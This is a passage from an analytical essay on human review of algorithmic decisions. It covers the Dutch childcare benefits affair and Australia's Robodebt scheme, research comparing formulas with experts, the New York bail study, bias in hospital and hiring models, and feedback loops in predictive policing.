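A radiologist controls almost none of these conditions. The vendor decides what to disclose about the tool's errors, the hospital sets the number of scans per hour and the rules on overrides, and the software's design determines how hard it is to reject a finding. The commentary therefore applies the conditions to every stage of a system's use, from purchase to retirement. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act cover three of the four conditions, leaving out time.

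EDPS uses a slightly different list, taken from a 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues. The list has no separate condition for time but requires reviewers to have "fitting intentions", meaning that they are trying to protect the people affected. This matters because a well-informed reviewer with plenty of time can still approve bad decisions if their employer rewards them for it.

### Green's alternative

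Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm in a high-stakes decision before it does so. The agency must first show that the use does not cross a "red line". Green argues that police use of facial recognition crosses that line, because greater accuracy would not make mass surveillance just, and good reviewers would only make it harder to oppose.

For other uses, the algorithm's role depends on how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests on the specific task, predicts something the agency can measure properly, and is open to inspection, including its code and training data. Decisions with higher stakes require stricter tests.

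| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, and use the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide without the algorithm |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, alone or with light supervision | People decide, and use the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

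Bail decisions require a good deal of discretion because a judge has to weigh risk against liberty. So even a simple, open score such as the PSA would need evidence that judges decide better with it.

If the agency wants people and the algorithm to work together, it must also test how well they do so. Green proposes laboratory experiments first with members of the public, which are quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who would use the system. After adopting the system, the agency would keep monitoring how people use it, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. The agency could keep human reviewers if it proved that they perform the role it claims for them.

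The agency then publishes its justification and must get approval from the public or an elected body before using the algorithm. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. City departments must report on a surveillance technology's purpose and effects, and the council must discuss the report in public before voting on the technology. State and federal agencies could use the American procedure for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal, take comments and answer them.

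Public approval is a separate safeguard from an agency's own approval, because an agency can thoroughly test an algorithm for a purpose that the people affected would reject. The EDPS also recommends public evaluation and approval before deployment, though as an addition to human review.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Two government scandals provide a test of both positions. The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance in advance and reclaimed it from those who turned out not to qualify. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials manually checked the highest-scoring ones. According to a 2021 Amnesty International investigation, the officials received no information about why an application had scored highly. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch Data Protection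 Authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

The officials also had little room for leniency. The tax authority read the law as requiring parents who had failed to document even a small part of their costs to repay the full year's allowance. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court for such cases, upheld that reading until October 2019. Tens of thousands of parents were harmed, many of them from immigrant families, and some received demands for tens of thousands of euros. The model was not responsible for all of this, because a separate team of fraud investigators stopped payments to whole groups of families who used the same childminding agency, without evidence against each family.

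In December 2020, a parliamentary committee found that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority, and the government resigned the following month.

A better-informed reviewer could have helped some parents, because an official who knew that citizenship had raised a score could have discounted it. But an official who sees one file at a time can't tell that a model flags foreigners too often, and no official could waive the repayment rule. Under Green's process, the tax authority would have had to publish the model's inputs, and lawyers would probably have objected to citizenship at once. That would have removed the discrimination from the model but left the repayment rule in place, because the rule came from the law and its interpretation.

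### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which aimed to recover supposed welfare overpayments going back to 2010, used no machine learning. Its central calculation was a division that anyone could do on paper. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that began in 2022, the Department of Human Services developed the scheme and a minister put it forward as a budget measure in 2015.

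Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave income over longer periods. The robodebt system divided that income evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 between July and December, then stopped work and correctly claimed benefits from January to June. Averaged over the tax year's 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 per fortnight. The system would count A$1,000 as unreported income in every fortnight on benefits and calculate a debt, even though the student had reported everything correctly. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that students were especially likely to have uneven incomes, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

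Before Robodebt, staff who noticed a mismatch would usually look for payslips or ask the employer. Under the scheme, recipients had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier, and the system used the average if they did not. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

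Accounts differ on the role staff played in Robodebt. The commission called the removal of "the human element" at the scheme's outset a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. EDPS writes that employees were formally responsible for checking the notices but often passed them without proper review because managers set volume targets. Both may be right about different stages of the scheme. The commission's finding supports human review, while the EDPS account supports Green, since reviewers had the power to stop a notice but strong reasons not to use it.

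Careful reviewers with enough time could have obtained the payslips and cancelled false debts one by one. Some tribunal members did reject debts based on averaging. The department did not appeal those rulings, which bound it only in the cases decided, and it kept sending notices to other people. The method itself was at fault, so someone had to stop its use for everyone.

A public approval process could have exposed Robodebt's flaws in 2015. Government lawyers had advised in late 2014 that income averaging would not comply with social security law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet said no new legislation was necessary. If the department had been required to publish its legal basis and test its debts against real payslips, welfare lawyers could have challenged the scheme before it began. Instead, APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) recounts that heavy public criticism started in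 2016 and the government did not stop relying on averages alone until November 2019.

### How institutional oversight can fail

Robodebt also shows how badly institutions can perform. Cabinet approved the scheme, and Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that it survived several inquiries by regulatory and oversight agencies. The Royal Commission criticised the offices of the Information Commissioner and the Ombudsman, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). In the Netherlands, the National Ombudsman condemned the treatment of 232 families in 2017, but the courts upheld the repayment rule for two more years.

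Green could answer that neither government used the process he proposes, because Cabinet decides in private and both ombudsmen came in after the harm had begun. That is a fair answer to the failures of secrecy, but it is less convincing about democratic approval. In 2013, Dutch politicians demanded a tougher line on benefit fraud after television reports about gangs that brought Bulgarians into the country to make false claims. A public vote that year might well have endorsed a harsh system, since the people most at risk were few and unpopular. Courts and equality law protect such groups better than a majority does, if the courts do their job.

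Audits have a different weakness, because they work with samples and averages. Suppose a fault affects 50 out of 100,000 benefit decisions, and an auditor examines 500 at random. The sample has a 78 per cent chance of containing none of the 50. A larger or better-targeted sample would help, but EDPS adds that sampling usually happens after the decisions have taken effect, and people outside the sample may get no remedy. A caseworker who sees every file has a chance to notice each of the 50.

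Approval also takes time. If a tool would detect cancers that doctors miss, every month of review means more missed cancers. Developers may update a system several times a year, and each update could invalidate the earlier tests. Green would require approval only above a certain level of risk, but he also makes unaided human judgment the default wherever evidence is lacking. This default favours the existing arrangement, even though nobody had to prove that unaided officials decide well. If officials are more biased than the algorithm, the delay harms the people they misjudge.

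Medicine has the same capacity problem. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) distinguishes central checks by regulators or accreditation laboratories, local checks by the hospital, and checks by the clinician who treats the patient. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the legal scholar Nicholson Price argues that current policy relies too much on the clinician. But a small rural hospital may have nobody who can run a local validation study, and a national regulator can't know that the hospital's scanner is unusually old.

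Finally, overseers may come to serve the organisation they oversee. An agency that wants an algorithm writes its own justification, often with evidence from the vendor. EDPS recommends six safeguards from the legal scholar Johann Laux, who assumes that overseers will be fallible or self-interested. Organisations would have to justify their systems in writing, and overseers would serve limited terms, decide in groups and have narrow mandates. People could challenge overseers in court, and overseers would have to publish how they work and how well they perform. EDPS warns that these safeguards may still fail if the organisation's norms are biased.

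Institutions also depend on reviewers for information. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, saw from individual files that Robodebt was raising debts that people did not owe, and she warned the head of her department in 2017. She had no power to suspend the scheme, and the people who did have that power did not act on her warning. The scheme continued for more than two years. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the quality of oversight depends on relationships among the professionals who use a system, its developers and the people it affects.

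## The case that models correct human judgment

Green would leave decisions to unaided officials unless someone has shown that an algorithm helps. People who believe that models mostly correct errors in human judgment reject this default. They cite decades of research in which simple formulas predicted at least as well as trained experts, and they want unaided judgment to be tested in the same way as a model.

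### Formulas against experts

Meehl's broken-leg example comes from a 1954 book that reviewed about 20 comparisons between experts and formulas. Each involved a prediction that researchers could later check, such as whether a prisoner would succeed on parole, and the expert and the formula had the same facts. The experts were never more accurate than the formulas. In 1966, the psychologist Jack Sawyer extended the review to studies in which the experts also had information that the formula lacked, such as an interview, and still found no evidence that they predicted better. This counts against the idea that reviewers add value by knowing more than the model, because an interview is the usual way to learn more.

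By 1996, the number of studies had grown to 136. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's later tally, in which the experts did better than the formulas in no more than 5 per cent of them. Nearly half were roughly ties. The typical formula matched the expert for much less money, and it often did better.

### A model that beats the person it copies

Most formulas of this kind learn from real outcomes. In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked whether a formula could improve on experts without them. He reanalysed Meehl's data from 29 clinical psychologists, each of whom had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic using only the patients' scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed every patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic.

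For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear regression that predicted that psychologist's ratings from the 11 scores, without using the hospitals' diagnoses. The 11 weights amount to a formula for how the psychologist usually read a profile. He then checked both the psychologists and their models against the diagnoses, and 25 of the 29 models were more accurate than the psychologist they were based on. When he fitted the models on a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72 per cent of the comparisons.

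The gain was small. The average correlation with the actual diagnosis (where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect) rose from 0.28 for the psychologists to 0.31 for their models. A formula based on the actual diagnoses, which added three of the scale scores and subtracted two others, reached 0.44. Using the diagnoses therefore improved on the psychologists' accuracy about five times as much as copying their judgments did. Those diagnoses were themselves judgments by other clinicians, and the study left out patients whose diagnosis was unclear.

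### Why copying helps

The explanation is that a model applies the same rule every time. Suppose a judge's estimate in each case equals the correct value plus a constant bias *b* and a random error *e*, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ. The mean squared error is then

E[(*b* + *e*)²] = *b*² + 2*b*E[*e*] + E[*e*²] = *b*² + σ²

because the middle term is zero. Error is the square of the bias plus the variance of the noise.

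If a judge's sentences are on average three months too long and vary around that average with a standard deviation of four months, the judge's mean squared error is 9 + 16 = 25. A model that copies the judge's average rule still makes every sentence three months too long, but its mean squared error is only 9. That is almost two-thirds lower, even though nobody has told the model what the correct sentences are.

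Averaging several people also removes noise. If 29 judges shared the same bias and their random errors were independent, the error of their average would be 9 + 16/29, or about 9.6. Goldberg found that the average rating of all 29 psychologists had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnosis, better than the typical model. A model of that average did slightly worse, at 0.33, presumably because little noise was left to remove.

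A linear model also loses any sound judgment that a weighted sum can't express. For example, a psychologist in Goldberg's data might have noticed that two scores mean more together than apart. Goldberg's equations separate this loss from the gain from consistency. For the typical psychologist, perfect consistency added about 0.07 to the correlation, and losing the subtler reading of profiles lowered it by about 0.05. So the psychologists did have some insight that the formula lacked, but their inconsistency reduced their accuracy more than the insight improved it.

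Professionals judging the same case can disagree much more than their managers suspect. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a test at an insurance company. Two underwriters who priced the same case independently typically differed by 55 per cent, while the company's executives had expected about 10 per cent.

In 1974, the psychologists Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tested formulas that gave each fact a random weight, fixing only whether it should raise or lower the prediction. On average, even these formulas predicted better than the experts. The experts had mostly contributed knowledge of which facts matter and in which direction, and the formulas combined those facts more reliably than they could.

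Biases that differ between people can cancel out as well. If half the judges in a courthouse are three months too harsh and the other half three months too lenient, a model of their average decision has no bias. But any bias the judges share remains in the model. Goldberg quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, who warned that if judges have the same misconception about some piece of information, a model of them "will also use a less-than-optimal strategy". Removing a shared bias takes evidence from outside the judges' decisions, which is why later research turned to outcomes.

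### New York's bail judges

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known modern comparison. It used records on about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on part of the data to predict whether a defendant would miss court if released, based on age, charge and criminal record, but not race. Under New York law, judges were supposed to consider only this risk when setting bail, so the study's main measure of "crime" is missed court dates. The researchers tested the model on cases that were not used to train it.

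Judges released almost half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1 per cent, and 56 per cent of those released missed court. This is strong evidence that judges made errors in releasing high-risk defendants, because the behaviour of those they released is on record.

The opposite error is harder to show because of selective labels. Assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar files can make the model look better than it is, because the judge may have jailed them for something that isn't in the file, such as a threat made in the courtroom.

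The researchers avoided part of this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges. Which judge hears a case depends largely on the court's schedule, so judges in the same courthouse see similar defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of the 90 miss court. Stricter judges release 80, of whom 15 miss court. The researchers would use the model to rank the 90 people whom the lenient judges released by risk, then count the ten riskiest as jailed. If seven of those ten missed court, 11 failures remain among 80 released defendants, four fewer than under the stricter judges. This comparison doesn't require guessing what jailed defendants would have done, because the model only jails people whom the lenient judges released. But it assumes that lenient judges are about as good as strict ones at using what they see in court.

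In New York, the model was much better than the stricter judges at choosing which defendants to jail beyond those a lenient judge would have jailed. The stricter judges jailed many low-risk defendants along with the next-riskiest ones.

The study's most quoted figures come from a simulation that covers all defendants. Following the model could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. These estimates are less secure than the comparison of lenient and strict judges, because they require assumptions about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. They also assume that the model makes the decisions, rather than advising judges who can overrule it.

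Kleinberg and colleagues also repeated Goldberg's experiment. They built a second model that predicted the judges' release decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, and it outperformed the judges. If the judges had learned useful things in the courtroom that weren't in the files, a model of their decisions based only on the files should have done worse than they did. Much of what they reacted to in the courtroom seems to have been noise.

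### What later studies confirmed and disputed

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* examined bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. When they did so, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of them chose their overrides no better than chance. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm, apparently because they used relevant private information and reacted less to vivid details. Some judges can therefore recognise when an override is justified, but a rule that lets every judge override the algorithm also gives that power to the large majority who, in this study, could not.

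Other researchers doubted that risk scores predicted reoffending any better than untrained people could. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed 400 people recruited online short descriptions of real defendants and asked whether each would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62 per cent of the time on average, against 65 per cent for COMPAS, the secret formula at issue in *State v. Loomis*. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result. But it also found that algorithms were more accurate than people on three other data sets, especially when participants were no longer told after each answer whether they were right. Judges seldom get such feedback, so the original experiment, which provided it, probably overstated the accuracy of human judgment.

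*Psychological AI* cites the finding about amateurs as a point against COMPAS, which uses more than 130 undisclosed variables. But the alternative it proposes is another formula, for which a computer selects the most useful facts, estimates a weight for each and rounds the weights. This is a good argument against secrecy and needless complexity, but it doesn't support unaided intuition.

A more serious challenge comes from the randomised trial in Dane County, whose analysts concluded that replacing the judge with the Public Safety Assessment would have made decisions worse. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, credits them with handling selective labels more rigorously than the heuristics researchers commonly use. This result and the New York one can both be true, because the New York researchers fitted a flexible model to hundreds of thousands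 of local cases, whereas the Wisconsin score is simple arithmetic based on records gathered elsewhere. The Wisconsin data also come from a judge who held hearings and may have been unusually good. Neither study shows whether another county's model is better than its judges.

### Is a biased model easier to repair?

Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist who worked on the New York study, accepts that algorithms can discriminate. In a 2019 essay, *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, he compared two of his own research projects and argued that discrimination by algorithms is easier to find and correct than discrimination by people.

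Sendhil Mullainathan and Marianne Bertrand sent about 5,000 invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. CVs with typically white names got 50 per cent more replies than equivalent ones with typically Black names. Establishing this took months of fieldwork, and the researchers still could not tell which managers were responsible or how to change them. Mullainathan later helped study a hospital algorithm that underrated the needs of Black patients because it used medical spending as a proxy for illness. In that study, the researchers could compare the algorithm's scores with patients' records, trace the error to the proxy and build a corrected version.

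An auditor can also test a model by submitting the same file a thousand times and changing only the defendant's name or neighbourhood. Nobody can run this test on a judge, who would soon recognise the file and might behave differently when watched. Repairing the model corrects the problem in every later case, while a training course has to work on each judge separately.

The argument depends on conditions that many real systems don't meet. Someone must keep records of the inputs, outputs and later outcomes, and let outsiders examine them. COMPAS fails this condition because its formula is secret. The system's owner must also have a reason to repair any faults found, such as a legal duty or the threat of losing a contract. Removing an input from a model is technically simple, but the Dutch tax authority used citizenship to score parents for years before the data protection authority ruled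 on it. The Robodebt scheme continued even after a compliance officer reported its fault.

An auditor also needs a sound standard to test against. For example, a model that reproduces unequal policing will look accurate if the auditor compares it with arrest records. The people who build a model can also introduce faults. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) draws lessons from criminal justice for other fields and treats better tools for building algorithms as part of the solution. So the claim that a biased model is easier to fix than a biased person is best read as conditional. It holds if the law gives someone access to the model and the power to demand the repair.

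### Diagnosis by a panel of simulated doctors

Goldberg's models owed their small advantage to consistency. Recent AI systems have a much larger advantage, at least in medical diagnosis. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, which it announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system simulates several doctors who suggest diagnoses, debate them and choose further tests. In the study, the system and the human physicians started without the full file and had to ask questions and order tests, as they would with a patient, before giving a diagnosis.

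Microsoft's MAI-DxO system correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of the hardest cases, 304 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist physicians correctly diagnosed 36 per cent with textbooks and internet searches and 22 per cent without, according to the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네* (Park, 2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent. Microsoft also estimates that the system saved money by ordering fewer unnecessary tests.

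Removing noise from a physician's judgment could hardly produce gaps this wide, so the system's broad medical knowledge probably accounts for much of its lead. But Park relays a criticism from TechCrunch that specialists or teams would normally handle such difficult cases, and the study's physicians were generalists. The cases also came from a medical journal, which selects puzzles with a definite and often unusual answer, so they don't measure how often the system would pursue a rare disease in a patient with an ordinary virus. The emergency results are therefore more informative about daily practice.

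All of the cases were simulated. EconoTimes points out in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) that the study did not establish whether patients would do better. Real patients forget symptoms, skip tests and get worse while waiting for results. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients.

### Leaving the decision to a tested model

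If a model is much more accurate than its human reviewer, the review can do harm, because the reviewer may overrule more right answers than wrong ones. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* cites studies from several fields in which people working with an accurate AI did worse than the AI alone. In 1970, Goldberg quoted with approval two colleagues who wrote that once researchers have captured an expert's strategy, "the human should be removed from the system".

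The legal scholar Nicholson Price makes a more careful version of this argument for medicine. As The Regulatory Review summarises it, Price would have regulators and medical organisations evaluate AI systems as independent tools that can work where medical expertise is scarce. Developers would test them with minimal oversight by clinicians, because a test in which an attentive specialist corrects the output is weak evidence of how the system would perform in a clinic without one. After approval, experts would check random samples of the system's work. Price expects such tools to improve access to care as well as accuracy, since they could serve patients who now have no specialist. Until such tools are available, he would give clinicians a narrow and clearly defined role in oversight, with training and support.

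Random checks can detect a general decline in accuracy quite well. Suppose a system normally errs in 5 per cent of cases, and experts review 200 cases a month and raise an alarm if they find 16 or more errors. If the error rate doubles to 10 per cent, they have an 86 per cent chance of raising the alarm in a given month. If nothing has changed, the chance of a false alarm is about 4 per cent. The checks work only if the experts can establish the right answer in the sampled cases, and they are much less useful for detecting a fault that affects only a few patients.

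Few current products would qualify for this treatment. Price gives the example of an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where it was developed but failed at others, because it had learned features of the hospital's equipment and surroundings instead of signs of disease. Fewer than 5 per cent of the AI systems that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 2012 and 2020 came with information on the racial make-up of their data. A regulator who took the proposal seriously would have to ask developers for far more evidence than they are used to supplying.

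Some doctors object to the whole approach. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, argue that population statistics can't provide the certainty that a decision about one patient often demands, and that doctors have to use clinical judgment to make up the difference. They imagine a pneumonia detector that flags 95 per cent of patients who have the disease and wrongly flags 10 per cent of those who don't. When it flags a particular patient, the doctor can't know whether that patient has pneumonia.

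A detector's accuracy statistics describe groups of patients, but they still help with the individual. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and the detector flags 95 of them and 90 of the healthy ones. A flag then raises a patient's chance of having pneumonia from 10 per cent to 51 per cent, which is a good reason to do another test before treatment. A doctor's judgment also rests on earlier patients and is also uncertain, so the choice between the doctor and the detector should depend on which makes fewer serious mistakes with the evidence available.

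Toma and Yusupov have a better point about coverage. They estimate that complete diagnosis would take between 50,000 and 150,000 specialised classifiers, and that approved devices cover less than 1 per cent of this. Their count is less relevant to a general system such as MAI-DxO, which does not need a separate program for every disease, but it supports approving models for specific tasks, with a doctor in charge of everything else. In-Mind rejects removing people entirely because that would cap performance at the AI's own level and give up the chance that people and AI could do better together.

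### What the measured outcome leaves out

The most important objection to this research is that it scores people on an outcome they may not have been trying to optimise. A judge may release a mother who is likely to miss court, because jailing her would put her children in care. The study would count that as a failed prediction, even if the judge predicted her behaviour correctly and decided that the children mattered more.

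Kleinberg and colleagues note that judges may care particularly about violent crime or racial inequality, so they checked whether the model's gains made either worse. In their simulations, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the model could achieve this while reducing racial disparities. If judges had been giving up some accuracy to reduce violent crime or racial inequality, they should have done better than the model on those aims, but they did not.

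Defenders of models can add that a county can write its other aims into the rule. For example, it could set and publish a higher threshold for jailing parents of young children. Every such parent would then get the same consideration, not just those who came before a sympathetic judge. The local teams that draw up release grids for the PSA already make such choices.

This reply works for aims that someone can define and record. The New York data could not show whether judges were protecting families or jobs, and no list of exceptions will include every good reason for mercy. The evidence on overrides has the same gap, because overrides that look random when scored against later misconduct may have been made for unrelated reasons. Some of those overrides will have been wise, and others will have been mistakes that the judge could later defend by citing mercy.

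The objection therefore matters less when more of the decision is prediction. In diagnosis, the doctor and the patient both want the right answer, so there is a strong case for following a tested model that finds it more often than the doctor does. Treatment also depends on what the patient wants, which an accurate diagnosis doesn't settle. A 90-year-old with a probable cancer, for example, may prefer to leave it alone.

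## The case that flawed models entrench human error

Formulas do best against experts when they can learn from an outcome that everyone trusts, such as whether a defendant came to court. People who worry about entrenchment argue that most institutions lack such outcomes and have only records of past decisions, such as how much officials spent, whom they hired and where they looked for crime. A model can predict these records accurately and still repeat the mistakes in them.

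### Predicting cost in place of illness

A proxy label creates bias when it understates the real target more for one group than another. Suppose a hospital wants to find its sickest patients and trains a model to predict spending. Two patients are equally ill, but one costs $8,000 a year to treat and the other $6,000, because the second has trouble getting to appointments. A model that predicted spending perfectly would rank the second patient as less ill. More data would not correct this error, because it would only improve the model's predictions of spending.

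*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published in *Science* in 2019 by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, found this error in a commercial tool, the hospital algorithm that Mullainathan later cited as easier to fix than a biased person. American health systems use such tools to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, they score about 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, the software automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk and prompted doctors to consider those above the 55th.

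The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their diagnoses, laboratory results and costs. Among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney failure than white patients with the same score. The tool predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but it was biased because care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggest several reasons for this gap, including poor transport, inflexible jobs, discrimination by doctors and distrust of them. Removing race from the tool's inputs could not have solved the problem, because race was not one of them.

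A simulation measured the effect on patients by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This increase measures the size of the bias, but no real model could achieve it, because the simulation used each patient's actual health in the year that a model would have to predict.

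In a more practical test, the researchers changed only the label, training new models on the same data to predict either total costs or the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group under the cost model and 26.7 per cent under the illness model. Using the illness model would have made the hospital somewhat less accurate at identifying its most expensive patients, since that model's highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 per cent of all spending, compared with 16.5 per cent for the cost model's.

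Doctors barely corrected the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. Picking the sickest among them would have given 26.9 per cent. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, so doctors were not responsible for the whole shortfall. The study shows that the tool was biased on a very large scale, but it does not show that selection was fairer before hospitals bought it, because it did not observe how doctors would have chosen patients without any score.

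Extra information can make a proxy problem worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* re-examines the same case to consider which inputs a model should have when its label is flawed. Suppose patients who live far from the hospital are sicker than average but visit less often. Including distance in a model that predicts cost will lower these patients' scores, so leaving it out would rank them more fairly.

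### Learning from whom a firm hired

A firm that trains a model on its own hiring records is partly training it to imitate its recruiters. In 2018, Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental CV-screening model that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". The model had learned from ten years of applications, most of them from men.

The opposite can also happen. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes a field experiment at a large company hiring software engineers. The company trained a model on several hundred thousand past applications to predict who would receive a job offer. In randomly chosen cases, the model then overrode the recruiters' decisions about whom to interview. Neither the candidates nor their interviewers knew about the experiment.

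Candidates the model picked but recruiters would have rejected were 14 per cent more likely to pass the interviews and receive an offer than candidates both would have picked. They were also 18 per cent more likely to accept an offer, and more productive once hired. The gains came mainly from people recruiters tended to overlook, such as graduates of less prestigious colleges and applicants without a referral or previous experience. The model also selected more women and racial minorities.

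Cowgill explains how biased records could produce this result, using the example of a recruiter who repeatedly chooses one of two candidates to interview. Type 1 candidates pass with probability *p*₁ and type 0 candidates with a lower probability, *p*₀. The recruiter favours type 0, but not consistently, and picks type 1 in a share *q* of cases, which is less than half. The records show only who received an offer, so type 1 successes appear at a rate of *qp*₁ and type 0 successes at (1 − *q*)*p*₀. A model trained on these records will always pick the type with the higher rate, so it corrects the recruiter's bias only if *qp*₁ is greater than (1 − *q*)*p*₀.

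If type 1 candidates pass 60 per cent of interviews and type 0 candidates 30 per cent, the outcome depends on how inconsistent the recruiter is:

| How often the recruiter picks type 1 | Recorded successes, type 1 | Recorded successes, type 0 | Model's choice | Pass rate, recruiter | Pass rate, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 24% | 18% | Always type 1 | 42% | 60% |
| 20% | 12% | 24% | Always type 0 | 36% | 30% |

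The model trained on the more consistent recruiter does worse than that biased recruiter, who at least let some of the better candidates through. Removing noise usually reduces error, but not when a person's usual choice is wrong. In this example, the tipping point comes when the recruiter picks type 1 a third of the time. It falls to a tenth if the two types pass 90 and 10 per cent of interviews, so less inconsistency is enough for the model to correct a more harmful prejudice.

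The calculation also assumes that interviewers are fair. If they fail half of the type 1 candidates who deserve to pass, both types appear to pass 30 per cent of the time. The model then cannot learn that type 1 is better, however inconsistent a recruiter who favours type 0 is. It also cannot learn this if the firm trains it on the recruiter's choices alone, because it will pick whichever type the recruiter usually picked.

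A hiring model can thus choose better than the recruiters it learned from if they interviewed enough of the applicants they undervalued, and if someone without the same prejudice then judged those applicants. The company Cowgill studied seems to have met both conditions, but it was one employer filling one kind of job. If a firm's recruiters never interviewed anyone without a degree, a model would have no evidence that some of those applicants were good.

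### Feedback loops in policing

Once a model makes the decisions, those decisions determine what data the next version can learn from. The standard example is software that predicts where crime will happen and so guides police patrols. Officers discover many offences only where they patrol, so the predictions affect which offences enter the data.

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but past records show 60 incidents in district A and 40 in district B. One patrol goes out each day and has a one-in-ten chance of finding a crime in either district. If the software assigns patrols in proportion to recorded incidents, A gets 60 patrols over 100 days and produces about six new records, while B gets 40 patrols and produces about four. The totals are now 66 and 44, which is still a 60-40 split. The new records will never correct the original error, because they reflect where the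 patrols went.

If the police instead send every patrol to the district with more records, all new records come from A. A's share of all records rises to 64 per cent after 100 days and 80 per cent after 1,000.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the process as an urn. Each recorded incident is a ball, red for district A and black for district B. Each day, the colour of a randomly drawn ball determines where the patrol goes. The ball then goes back into the urn, along with a second ball of the same colour if the officer finds a crime. When crime rates are equal, the long-run share of red balls follows a Beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with 60 red and 40 black balls, that share averages 60 per cent and will probably settle between 50 and 70 per cent. Because the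 districts have the same crime rate, where it settles depends only on the old records and luck.

If patrols find crime slightly more often in B than in A, say 11 per cent of the time rather than 10, the model eventually sends every patrol to B, whatever the starting records. This can take extremely long if the software keeps every record. If both districts start with equal numbers of records, the total would have to grow about 1,500-fold before B had twice as many as A. Software that discards old records can reach that point much sooner. When Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California, and gave each record a 1 per cent chance of disappearing every day, the patrols all ended up in one district within 1,000 days.

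The Oakland data came from a 2016 study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, *To predict and serve?* They fed the city's drug-crime records into the published algorithm behind PredPol, a widely used program, and compared its predictions with estimates of drug use from a public health survey. They found that the software would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. The records were uneven. According to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016), West Oakland and the area around International Boulevard had 200 times more drug arrests than other places. In the data that Ensign and colleagues used, the district with the most records had 609 incidents and a randomly chosen district had seven, although estimated drug use was only 56 per cent higher in the first.

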